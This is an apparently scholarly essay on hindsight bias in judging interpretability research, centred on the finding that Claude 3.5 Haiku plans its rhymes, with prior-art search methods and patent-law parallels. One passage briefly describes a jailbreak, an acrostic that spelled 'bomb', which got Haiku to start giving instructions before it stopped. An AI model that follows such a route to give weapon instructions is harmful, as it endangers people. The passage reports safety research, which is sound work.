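In *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), Slovic and Fischhoff asked whether the bias also affects how people judge science. They were concerned about observers who call a study's results highly predictable and conclude that the study was unnecessary. In three experiments, they found that people tend to believe they knew all along what a study would find.

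One of their questions was how likely an experiment was to give the same result if repeated. People who knew the first result were more confident that it would recur than people who had only considered it as a possibility. This matters for replication as well as credit, because a reader who no longer finds the result surprising may not see the need for a second test.

### How large the bias is

Two meta-analyses found that hindsight bias is real but modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the overall effect small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished.

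Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated one experiment from the 1975 paper and one from the 1977 paper, and found the bias in both. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered repeat of the same 1975 experiment in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not.

The table gives each effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers.

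| Source | Evidence | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | 122 studies | about 0.35 (converted from a correlation of 0.17) |
| Guilbault and colleagues | 95 studies | 0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | Repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment, 890 people | 0.60 |
| Chen and colleagues | Repeat of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment, 608 people | 0.40 |
| Seda and colleagues | Repeat of Fischhoff's second experiment, 431 people | 0.12 |

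If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. So the bias is easy to detect in a large group, but many people in that group will show little or none of it.

The Brazilian result looks more like a weak effect than no difference. The figure of 0.12 comes from an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons, and its reported 95% interval, 0.07 to 0.37, excludes zero. The original experiment's results were also uneven. Students who had to ignore a report of a British victory over the Gurkhas gave that outcome a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who had read no outcome. FORRT's replication catalogue entry for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications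 of Fischhoff's paper and one success, but the two failures may be the same study, since they have similar titles and describe their main result in nearly identical words.

### Experts and scientists

There is much less evidence about experts. Fifteen doctors read a real case history and estimated the likelihood of four possible diagnoses. Four other groups of doctors were each told that a different one of the four was correct, then estimated the probability they would have given it without knowing. Their estimates were higher than those of the fifteen who didn't know. Medical training evidently does not remove the bias, although this was a small test on a single case.

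Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task can change the size of the effect. But they combined studies of many kinds of task, and familiarity with a task isn't the same as years of research in a field. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues compared novices with experts in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, but even in 2025 they described this work as exploratory. Professional bodies have had to borrow from research on students. For example, the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence uses the Nixon experiment in its guidance on judging analysts' past reports.

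There is even less evidence on working scientists. Slovic and Fischhoff studied judgments about scientific results, but they were mainly interested in how lay observers evaluate research. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on interpretability researchers. Specialists might do better, since they have thought about the alternatives and may remember them. But they also know enough to explain almost any result, which could make a new one seem more obvious to them.

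*Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people estimated a numerical property of several objects, then learned some of the true values. Their memories of their own estimates shifted towards the truth even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same type. This hindsight bias appeared alongside better estimates for new objects, which suggests that it is partly a side effect of learning. If the same holds for researchers, someone who has spent a year reading about planning in language models may already misremember what they expected about rhymes before they read the rhyming result.

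### When the bias disappears or reverses

Very surprising outcomes can have the opposite effect. Mazursky and Ofir reported in 1990, and again in 1997, that people who learned of a highly unexpected outcome sometimes rated it less likely in hindsight than others had in foresight. They attributed this to people treating their own astonishment as evidence that they could never have expected the result.

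This seems to conflict with Fischhoff's finding that the less likely an outcome seemed beforehand, the more a report of it raised its judged odds. But none of his outcomes was astonishing. Students who hadn't been told the outcome gave the least likely one an average probability of 6.3%, and the descriptions of the events were vague enough to make any of the outcomes believable.

Pezzo proposed in 2003 that the direction of hindsight bias depends on whether people can make sense of the outcome. An unexpected result prompts them to look for an explanation. If they find one, the surprise fades and the result seems predictable. If they don't, they stay surprised, and the bias may disappear or reverse. On this account, the same finding could affect people differently at different stages of a study. A researcher who sees an odd feature in a graph and can't explain it may feel that nobody could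 have predicted it, while someone who reads about the feature in a finished paper, with a clear account of what it does, may wonder why anyone was surprised.

Suppose the specialist gave planning 15% but now says she would have given it no more than 5%. At 5%, her shift index is $(5-15)/(100-15)$, or about −0.12. The surprisal calculated from her memory is 4.3 bits instead of 2.74, so she now overstates her surprise.

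### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't help much. *Hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that took no precautions against a flood. Of the people who didn't know that a flood had followed, 76% thought one so unlikely that precautions were unnecessary. Of those who did know, 57% found the city negligent, as did 56% of another group who knew but were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias. Fischhoff's students had similar trouble when he told them to ignore what they knew.

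The best-supported remedy is to make people explain how things could have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff found that the bias shrank when they made people consider other possible results of an experiment. Neuropsychologists also showed less bias about a diagnosis when they had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct. For the rhyming result, a reviewer could write down how a model might produce good rhymes by improvising, and what an attribution graph would look like in that case, before judging whether planning was predictable.

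Considering alternative results reduces hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it, and it may backfire if the reviewer tries to list too many. Someone who tries to list ten alternatives and gets stuck after three may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual result was the only plausible one. One or two well-developed alternatives are probably better than a long list. Even then, the reviewer ends up with a more careful judgment made after learning the result, not the probability they would have given beforehand.

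### Which way readers and authors err

Readers are more likely to understate a surprise than to overstate it, because they usually learn the result and its explanation together, often from the title or abstract. According to Pezzo's account, a good explanation makes a result look predictable. Some readers called Claude's rhyme planning obvious after Anthropic published it. They may have been right, but hindsight bias would have pushed them towards that view even if they were wrong.

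Authors can overestimate or underestimate how surprising their result was. In the months before publication, they explain it, discuss it and learn related facts, all of which can make it seem less surprising. Meuer and Oeberst (2022) point out that hindsight bias also appears in written work such as Wikipedia articles. An introduction drafted after the result could similarly select the earlier research that leads up to it, making the finding look like the natural next step.

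But authors can also overstate how unlikely a result had seemed, because they remember the moment when a graph made no sense to them. They also stand to gain from a surprising result, especially if they are promoting a method that searches without a hypothesis. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded that hindsight bias probably has more to do with how people think than with what they want, but most of the people in such experiments had no method to promote. A reader therefore can't correct an author's statement about what they expected by applying a standard adjustment such as 0.14, because the author may remember the result as either more or less expected than it was.

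## What authors say they expected

Researchers who report a surprise can usually offer only their own word for what they expected. The best-documented example is the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Team members described their earlier expectations in several places, and their accounts don't quite match.

### How Haiku ends a rhyming line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku added, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then drew an attribution graph for the last word. Many of the important features were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. If Haiku had been improvising, they would have become active near the end of that line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for words that would complete the rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit".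 In the middle of the line, the "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

The researchers tested this by changing Haiku's activity. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit". Changing the planned word had an effect only at the line break. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases, usually rewriting the rest of the line to lead up to it.

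These experiments are good evidence that Haiku can choose a rhyme before it writes the line, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their dictionary may have lacked the right features for the rest, or Haiku may sometimes improvise. If it does, the team's original guess was right for some poems.

### What the team said about its guess

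In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". Further on, it explained that the team had guessed that Claude wrote word by word, without much forethought, and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They therefore expected the graph to contain two parallel paths, one to make sure the last word made sense and one to make sure it rhymed.

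Lindsey and colleagues also stated this expectation in the research paper, so Anthropic didn't add it just to make a better story for general readers. They wrote that they "initially hypothesized" improvisation and described the circuit they expected, in which features for rhyme and features for meaning would jointly promote "rabbit".

Perrigo's TIME article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the scientists had expected Claude to pick its words one by one and seek a rhyme only at the end. This is a journalist's paraphrase, and it follows the announcement so closely that it probably isn't independent evidence. Perrigo added that the finding went against the conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters" that language models are merely sophisticated autocomplete, but this describes what some of the public expected, not what the team expected.

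Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong the day it came out. A reader asked, in effect, how the team could have failed to expect planning. Someone writing as a member of the team replied that they had held "various hypotheses (including 'unknown unknowns')", and that this kind of planning in poetry hadn't obviously been the best of them until they saw the evidence. "Unknown unknowns" covers any possibility the team hadn't thought of, so the writer was describing a spread of beliefs much like that in the invented specialist's forecast.

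Converting these statements to rough probabilities shows how far apart they are. The team gave no numbers, so the ones below are only a plausible reading of the words.

| Statement | Probability of planning beforehand | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The team set out to show that Haiku didn't plan | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |
| The team's guess was improvisation | 0.25 | 2.0 bits |
| Planning was one of several hypotheses, and not obviously the best | 0.35 | 1.5 bits |

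According to all of the statements, planning was not the hypothesis the team favoured, but the statements differ on how confident the team was. People normally set out to demonstrate something they strongly believe, whereas the forum reply is compatible with the team having thought planning almost as likely as its preferred hypothesis.

The difference may have an innocent explanation. The paper has 27 authors, and "we" may refer to different people in different places. The person who chose the poem may have been sure the model was improvising while a colleague was undecided. "Set out to show" may also loosely describe an aim rather than a belief. A less innocent explanation is that whoever wrote the reply was responding to criticism and so had a reason to make the original guess sound less confident. Whoever wrote the announcement had the opposite incentive, since a bigger surprise makes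 a better story. The truth may well lie between the two accounts, but we can't tell where from the statements alone.

The researchers set out to show that the model doesn't plan, so they must already have thought of planning. The paper also presents improvisation and planning as the two ways one might imagine a model writing verse. Described this broadly, the finding was a possibility they had considered but thought unlikely. A researcher who worked by guessing and then testing would probably have reached planning on the second guess. The test need not have taken much effort or compute either. One could train a probe on the model's activity at each line break and see whether it can predict the last word of the next line.

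The rhyming result is weaker support for searching without a hypothesis than its fame suggests. The graph may have saved the team some effort, and it certainly supplied details. Haiku stores several candidate words at once at the line break and works backwards from one of them to choose the words in between. Lindsey and colleagues argue that such details are often hard to guess even when the broad mechanism isn't surprising. That is reasonable, but the statements about improvisation only show that the team had the broad mechanism wrong, not that the details were hard to guess.

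### The reader who found it shocking

The reader on LessWrong wrote, "I found it shocking they didn't think the model plans ahead." The reader argued that language models since at least GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had written poetry too well not to be anticipating their rhymes by at least a handful of tokens (words or pieces of words). The team found planning over a similar distance, since "rabbit" is the seventh word of its line.

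Hindsight bias may explain some of the shock, since the reader already knew the result. But the argument doesn't depend on the result, and anyone who had read GPT-2's verse could have made it years earlier. It is fair to judge the argument by how good it would have seemed then, and by that standard it is suggestive but not conclusive. A model could write passable verse by improvising most of the line and then finding a last word that fits both the sense and the rhyme, and English has plenty of easy rhymes. To make the argument convincing, someone would have had to show that the model's lines led up to their rhymes more naturally than improvisation allows.

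Other readers in the same discussion treated the evidence of planning as important news, so expectations differed even within one forum. Elsewhere online, after publication, a member of the team gave another argument that models plan. When a model writes "an astronomer", its choice of "an" over "a" has to depend on the noun it is about to write. Anyone could have made this argument, too, before the graph existed. Such arguments seem easier to think of once one knows which conclusion they should support.

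The writer of the team's reply to the shocked reader also said that they had doubted only that this kind of planning was the best explanation of how models write poetry, not that models plan ahead in general. This is consistent with the announcement, which was describing the poetry study when it mentioned an attempt to show that the model didn't plan. The result therefore didn't overturn a belief among specialists that language models never plan. Lindsey and colleagues themselves cite earlier evidence of planning in language models.

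### Features that looked like a bug

The same reply claimed more generally that interpretability researchers are often surprised by the specific mechanism a model uses, even when it seems obvious in hindsight. The writer's example came from an earlier project, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a very small, one-layer language model. Some of these were "the in context" features, which are active on the word "the" only in a particular kind of text.

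According to the reply, the team was at first quite surprised to find features that combine the word "the" with the kind of text it appears in, and took them for a sign of a bug in its setup. The researchers spent a while investigating before they understood why the model had them. The likely reason is that these features help the model predict the next word, since the nouns that follow "the" in a mathematics paper are different from those in a novel. The writer added that this "now feels obvious".

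This example is less famous than the rhymes, but it is better evidence for searching without a hypothesis. With the rhymes, the team had thought of planning and judged it less likely. Researchers who suspect a bug when they see a feature probably hadn't considered that a model might contain it. If so, nobody would have trained a probe for "the" in mathematical prose. The team evidently didn't expect these features, even though specialists already knew in general that models use context to interpret words.

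The example involves what the researchers did as well as what they felt. People who suspect a bug look for it, and they may leave dated records such as messages, rerun experiments or code changes. A team could publish these records to show that its members had behaved like people who were surprised. The reply itself is weaker evidence, because its writer was recalling events from at least a year and a half earlier. The remark that the features now feel obvious suggests that memory had, if anything, made them seem less surprising, as Pezzo's account of hindsight bias predicts.

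### Three surprises in ten studies

When Anthropic announced studies of ten behaviours, it wrote that the team was "often surprised" and gave three examples. One was the planning of rhymes. Another came from the study of hallucinations, in which models make things up. Haiku has a circuit, active by default, that leads it to decline to answer, and features for a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, switch this circuit off. The third was a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The prompt led Haiku to spell out "bomb" from the first letters of four words and begin giving instructions. Haiku detected the danger well before it could stop, because features for grammar and consistency kept it going until the end of the sentence.

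The announcement describes a failed prediction only for the rhymes. It calls the default refusal "counter-intuitive" but doesn't mention what the team had expected. Part of that finding was fairly predictable. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model trained to guess the next word should be expected to make things up, so it makes sense to look for something added in later training to prevent this. Earlier work with SAEs had also found features for known and unknown names. The surprising part was presumably that Haiku's default is to decline rather than to answer. The announcement gives no earlier expectation for the jailbreak.

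Other results in the announcement sound surprising because Anthropic contrasts them with alternatives. Haiku might have memorised the answers to sums or used the longhand method taught in school, and it might have memorised the answer to the question about Dallas. Anthropic introduces these alternatives as possibilities, not as predictions. For the Dallas question, Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models can reason in two steps. Rejecting an alternative that nobody believed isn't a surprise, though the contrast can help explain a result to a newcomer.

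The three examples can't show that the method produces a surprise about 30% of the time, partly because they are an incomplete list of the surprises. The team was also surprised that features for reward-model biases were active in every dialogue, but that finding isn't among the three. The three also leave out a less flattering result from the study of hallucinations. Lindsey and colleagues expected that activating the features for unknown names would make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Michael Jordan. It didn't, and they took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. A full count would include unexpected results like this one, which an announcement has little room for.

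The team also chose the ten studies from the minority of prompts whose graphs were informative, and Lindsey and colleagues call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". Nobody knows what studying the other prompts would have shown. Even in a random sample of ten behaviours, three surprises would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Even a complete count of surprises would need a baseline. Suppose a researcher gives her favourite hypothesis a probability of 70% in each of ten studies. If she is well calibrated, she should expect to be wrong about three times, so three surprises would be normal even for someone who understands language models fairly well. The same record could be used to argue for searching without a hypothesis, because of the three surprises, or for guessing first, because of the seven correct guesses. Choosing between these approaches would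 require knowing how much each wrong guess would have set back the research and whether the right answer was further down her list of hypotheses.

The count does show that, at least once, a team of specialists had a definite idea of how a model did something, looked inside it and found that the idea was wrong. One such case is enough to show that specialists' favourite guesses can't replace examining the model.

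### How much weight to give an author's word

The most useful statements by authors are dated notes from before the result, such as a project plan or a message to a colleague describing what the graph should look like. Hindsight can't change what these notes contain, although authors can still choose which ones to show. If someone on the rhyming project sent a message predicting two parallel paths, it would be better evidence than all the later descriptions combined.

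The next best evidence is a specific expectation, reported in the paper, that turned out to be wrong. Authors usually write it down after they know the result, so they may misremember how confident they were, but readers can still judge whether the expectation was plausible. For example, the hypothesis that a model improvises its rhymes is sensible, it makes a definite prediction about where the important features should be, and a rhyming couplet is a good test of it. This makes it believable that the team started from that hypothesis.

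A general statement that the results were surprising is weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues write, "Many of our results surprised us," but a reader can't examine that claim without knowing what they had expected. Interviews and forum replies from after publication are the weakest evidence, because more time has passed, the speaker may not be the person who held the expectation, and the question may influence the answer. They can still contain valuable details, as the story of the suspected bug does, but those details need support from an older source.

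The ranking can be expressed as a ratio. Let $E$ mean that the authors really did expect something else, and $T$ that they make a certain statement about it. The statement multiplies the odds on $E$ by

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(T \mid \text{not } E)} .$$

Suppose 60% of teams with a wrong expectation describe it specifically in their paper, and 15% of teams without one describe one anyway. A specific description then multiplies the odds by 4, which turns even odds into a probability of 80%. Suppose also that 80% of teams with a wrong expectation write that they were surprised, and so do 50% of the others. The general statement multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which gives about 62%. (All of these percentages are invented, and no one seems to have measured the real ones.)

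How strongly a statement of surprise counts as evidence depends on what authors gain and lose by making it. In most fields, admitting a wrong guess is slightly embarrassing, so few people would invent one, which makes the admission believable. In interpretability, authors can also promote a method by describing a wrong guess that it corrected. Lindsey and colleagues discuss their surprises in a passage on the value of methods that make few assumptions, and Perrigo opened his article with the rhyming couplet. Readers should therefore give such an admission less credit than they would in other fields.

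But admitting a specific wrong guess can hurt a team's reputation. The shocked reader thought less of the team for not having expected planning, and others may point out earlier work that should have prevented the wrong guess. A vague statement of surprise brings much of the same benefit with very little risk, since nobody can call it naive. This is another reason to trust specific statements more. Lindsey and colleagues also volunteered that they had not formally registered their hypotheses, which would be odd to mention if they were trying to make their claim of surprise look stronger than it was.

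A sincere statement about expectations can still be hard to use. In 2021, Ludwig Schubert and colleagues described "high-low frequency detectors" in a network that classifies images. These artificial neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a small patch of the image and smooth areas on the other. The researchers wrote that they wouldn't have expected to find such a thing beforehand, whereas curve detectors hadn't surprised them. Their willingness to call some findings unsurprising makes the claim more informative than a general statement of surprise. However, they reported only that they had no expectation, not that a prediction had failed, so a reader has less to examine than in the rhyming case.

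Authors sometimes make claims about other people's expectations instead of their own. *What's the plan?* (2026), a later study of rhymed poetry and question answering, reports planning in models with as few as a billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), which it describes as smaller "than previously thought". The phrase doesn't identify who in the field thought so, or when. Authors can't establish this from their own memories, so they would need to cite someone. In this case they could cite a study, mentioned by Lindsey and colleagues, that found no evidence of planning in small models. The introduction to *What's the plan?* also argues that planning is plausible in language models because people plan what they are going to say, so less than a year after the rhyming result, planning had become a natural hypothesis to start from.

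### Claiming foresight and claiming surprise

Psychologists have long worried about researchers claiming foresight they didn't have, the opposite of overstating their surprise. In 1998 the social psychologist Norbert Kerr called this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher finds an unexpected pattern in the data, thinks of a hypothesis that would explain it, and then writes the paper as though the hypothesis had come first.

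HARKing can make a chance result look like a successful prediction. Suppose someone makes 20 independent comparisons, none of which reflects a real effect, and counts a result as significant if it would occur by chance 5% of the time. The probability of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If the paper presents a hypothesis based on such a result as the one the study was designed to test, readers will think the hypothesis survived a test it could easily have failed.

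Authors who exaggerate a surprise deny having expected a result that they did expect, which is the reverse of HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). This gives the method too much credit, though it doesn't make the finding less reliable. In both cases, authors misreport what they believed before the result to suit what their field rewards. Journals that want confirmed hypotheses encourage HARKing, and a field that values discovery encourages authors to describe their findings as unexpected.

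The team behind the rhyming study could easily have HARKed by citing the earlier evidence of planning, presenting planning as its hypothesis and reporting a successful prediction. It reported a wrong guess instead, which is a good reason to believe that it really made that guess, but not that it held the guess as firmly as the announcement implies.

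## Searching earlier papers and forum discussion

Authors can describe only their own expectations, so finding out whether another specialist had already thought of a result requires searching earlier papers, blogs and forums. Patent examiners do a similar search to check whether an invention is new, and they call everything public before a certain date the "prior art". A prior-art search for an interpretability finding is a dated, documented search for earlier statements of it.

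### How to run the search

Anyone who knows a result can find passages that seem to predict it, so the searcher should fix the rules before starting.

1. Fix the cutoff date. Outsiders rarely know when the method produced its first relevant output, so they may have to settle for a range. For the rhyming result, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and published its findings on 27 March 2025, so the team probably drew the graph between those dates. A source from before October 2024 counts, a source from between the two dates counts with a caveat, and a later one doesn't count.

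2. Restate the finding at three grains. The coarse version might be that language models plan ahead. The middle version is that a model settles on a rhyme before it writes the line, then chooses the words in between to lead up to it. The fine version is that features for several candidate words are active at the line break, and that one of them promotes particular words earlier in the line.

3. Search under several vocabularies. Researchers who studied whether models prepare for later words have called it planning, look-ahead, anticipation and pre-caching. Someone who searched only for "planning" could miss half of the relevant work.

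4. Record every query, with its date, its exact words, the place searched and the number of results read. Include the queries that found nothing, and search just as hard for the opposite claim, in this case that models improvise.

5. Grade each hit at each grain. The top grade is for a source that states the mechanism, meaning how the model does it internally. The next is for one that states the phenomenon, meaning what the model does but not how. A third source might only imply the finding, so that a reader needs a further step to reach it. The lowest grade is for a passage that is merely compatible with the finding and would read just as well if the finding were false. Note separately how confident the writer was.

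Hindsight is most likely to bias the grading step, so the best grader is someone who doesn't know the result. The searcher could show them the old passage beside two statements, "the model plans its rhymes" and "the model improvises its rhymes", and ask which, if either, the passage supports.

### Anticipation and obviousness in patent law

US patent law has two tests that are useful here. A single earlier source "anticipates" an invention if it discloses every element of it. An invention that passes this test may still be unpatentable because it was obvious, meaning that a person of ordinary skill in the field would have arrived at it from what was already known. An examiner may combine several sources to show obviousness.

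The two tests correspond roughly to the distinction between unconceived and discounted results. If one earlier source contains every element of a finding, somebody had conceived of it. The obviousness test concerns whether specialists should have expected it. The match is inexact because a source can anticipate an invention only if it would enable a skilled person to make it, whereas a passing hunch is enough to show that someone had thought of a result. The law is still a good guide to sources that describe an idea and advise against it. Such a source can still anticipate an invention, and its advice counts as evidence that the invention wasn't obvious.

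Judges in patent cases already know that an invention works when they decide whether it was obvious. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court told courts to establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differed from it and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. It added that they could consider more objective signs, such as a long-felt need and others' failure to meet it, partly to guard against hindsight. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the Court upheld a patent on a battery and took into account that experts had doubted it would work. Failed attempts and expert doubts are useful evidence because they date from before anyone knew the answer, so hindsight can't change them.

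The Court returned to the subject in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor. It warned judges about hindsight bias but rejected a lower court's rigid rule for controlling it, which required a specific reason in the prior art for combining known parts. The Court added that when a problem has only a few known and predictable solutions, trying each one may be obvious.

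In a study published in 2006, the law professor Gregory Mandel tested how strongly hindsight affects these judgments. His participants read about an inventor's problem and the prior art available at the time. In one scenario, the inventor wanted to teach people to throw different baseball pitches. Of the participants who weren't told the inventor's solution, 24% said a solution would have been obvious, compared with 76% of those who were told. A warning about hindsight, like the ones judges give to jurors, made no significant difference.

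If the participants' underlying opinions followed a bell curve, the gap between 24% and 76% would be about 1.4 standard deviations, more than three times the average effect that Guilbault and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because "would some solution have been obvious?" and "was this solution obvious?" are slightly different questions. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to judge whether a finding was predictable by asking reviewers if it seems obvious.

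### Earlier work on planning

Several studies from before October 2024 bear on whether language models prepare for words they have yet to write. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's activity on a single token can be used to predict tokens beyond the next one, using GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York". The researchers copied its activity on "in" into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then produced the same continuation. With a prompt trained for this purpose, they recovered the token after the next one more than 48% of the time. A table of which tokens usually follow which was right 20% of the time.

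This shows that the activity contains information about later words, but not that the model planned them. Whatever leads a model to write "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in" also makes "York" likely. The method was right 95% of the time when the model was most confident about its next token and only 26% when it was least confident, as one would expect if much of the success came from stock phrases.

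Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, named the two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model prepares for later words by computing something that doesn't help with the current one. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the current word, and this happens to help with later words too. To distinguish between the two, they trained some models "myopically". Ordinary training uses errors on later words to adjust the model's calculations on earlier words too, which teaches it to prepare. Myopic training blocks that adjustment. If a myopic model performs nearly as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model was doing little pre-caching.

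They first tried this on an artificial task that a small model could solve only by preparing values in advance. In one version, the ordinary model's error was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, the same as for a model that always answers zero. So models of this type can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. On ordinary text, myopic training made a small GPT-2-type model only slightly worse, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The gap grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues judged that pre-caching was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote that such models seem to be "planning for the future" in a way that smaller ones cannot.

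A later experiment supports the cautious reading of *Future Lens*. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained simple maps on the activity of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that looked pre-cached contributed less to these predictions than features useful for the immediate next token. The paper appeared after the cutoff, so it can't count as a hit, but a searcher can use it to judge how much an older hit had shown.

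The clearest earlier evidence of a network looking ahead came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They ran it without the program's usual search through possible moves, so any look-ahead had to happen within the network itself. The network handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token, so the researchers could examine its activity square by square. They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not.

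In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that altered the best move, then copied the activity on one square from the changed position into the original. The square where Leela's second move would land (the third move of the sequence, counting the opponent's reply) mattered unusually often. Disrupting the activity on that square in one middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55. They also found a component that carried information from the third move's square back to the square of the current move. Setting one of this component's connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe on the network's activity identified the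 third move with 92% accuracy.

In both Leela and Haiku, a representation of a future step influences an earlier step. But Leela isn't a language model, and chess rewards looking ahead far more obviously than everyday text does. So someone could accept the chess result and still expect a language model to improvise.

Searchers who follow citations forward from the chess paper will also find work they have to exclude because it came after the rhyming result. In May 2025, two months after that result, Cruz reported in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. That is closer to Haiku's several candidate rhymes than anything in the original chess paper, which used puzzles with a single best line. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which repeats the original analyses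 on other puzzles, appeared even later.

### A forum post about rhymes

None of these studies mentions poetry. The closest match is the forum post *Anticipation in LLMs*, online by April 2024. Its author asks whether models need to think ahead to write as well as they do, and uses rhyming verse as a main example. In a poem about an angry turtle, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 rhymed "true" with "you" in the line "If you take the time, he'll be friends with you". The author points out that few words that rhyme with "true" would naturally follow "with", so the model seems to have set up the rhyme before reaching it. This is the same kind of evidence as Haiku's use of "like" to prepare for "a starving rabbit".

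The author even suggests that a model might choose a pair of rhymes and that this choice might influence other words before the rhymes appear. This covers both parts of the middle-grain finding. *What's the plan?* later called them forward planning (representing the goal early) and backward planning (choosing the words in between to suit it).

But the author argues against the idea. In poetry, a line that follows one ending in "true" often contains words that tend to come before "you". A model could learn this pattern and reach the rhyme without representing it in advance. The author also noticed that the second word of a rhyming pair usually fitted the poem less well than the first, as if the model had added it just to complete the rhyme.

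Other tests also suggested a lack of anticipation. GPT-4 could work out the result of applying several functions to a number, but when asked which order of functions would produce a given result, it reliably chose the wrong one. It also failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", because it tended to use "saw" as a verb and then got stuck. The author concluded that recent models could probably write surprisingly sophisticated text without anticipation, but had "no doubts" that a suitably trained model could anticipate.

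The table grades the four sources from before the cutoff at each grain.

| Source | Models plan ahead | The rhyme comes before the line | Several candidates at the line break | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Implies it | Compatible | Compatible | No claim about planning |
| Wu and colleagues | States the mechanism | Compatible | Compatible | Tentative, for larger models |
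| Jenner and colleagues | Implies it | Compatible | Compatible | Firm, but only for chess |
| *Anticipation in LLMs* | States the phenomenon | States the phenomenon | Compatible | Doubtful |

At the coarse grain, the finding had clear precedents. At the middle grain, one post describes all of it, so the idea of rhyme planning already existed. The post's author considered the idea with some care and concluded against it, which fits what the Haiku team said about its own guess. There may be a direct link between the two, since the post's author thanks Adam Jermyn for comments and the Haiku paper lists an Adam Jermyn as an author. If this is the same person, at least one member of the team had probably encountered both the idea and the case against it.

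No source in the table describes the fine-grained finding, but part of it had a precedent. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work, apparently a 2024 study by Pochinkov and colleagues, which found that a model's activity on the line breaks between paragraphs contains information about the next paragraph's topic. They also mention studies in which models stored information on commas and full stops. A specialist who already suspected planning might therefore have looked at the line break first. But nothing in these sources suggests that Haiku would keep both "rabbit" and "habit" active there.

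The tests for obviousness have mixed results here. There were only two broad ways to write a rhyming line, so trying both was obvious under the Court's reasoning about a small number of known solutions. But the forum author had looked for clear evidence and found none, which counts as both a failed attempt and an informed doubt. An informed person in 2024 could reasonably have leaned either way on rhymes, but would have been wrong to call planning in language models unheard of.

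How much credit the result deserves depends on how specifically the claim is stated. Anthropic's announcement presented the rhymes as "powerful evidence" that models may think well beyond the next word. Wu and colleagues had already made a tentative version of that broad claim. The case for novelty is stronger for the details and for the first direct demonstration in verse.

### Checking the search against other people's lists

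A later paper's related-work section is a useful check because someone else did the searching. *What's the plan?*, which Maar et al. presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, lists three earlier studies that found implicit planning in particular language models (Pochinkov et al., Men et al. and Wu et al.). It describes the Haiku work as the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation, which supports the conclusion that nobody had published a direct test on verse. But its related-work section doesn't mention *Future Lens* or the chess paper.

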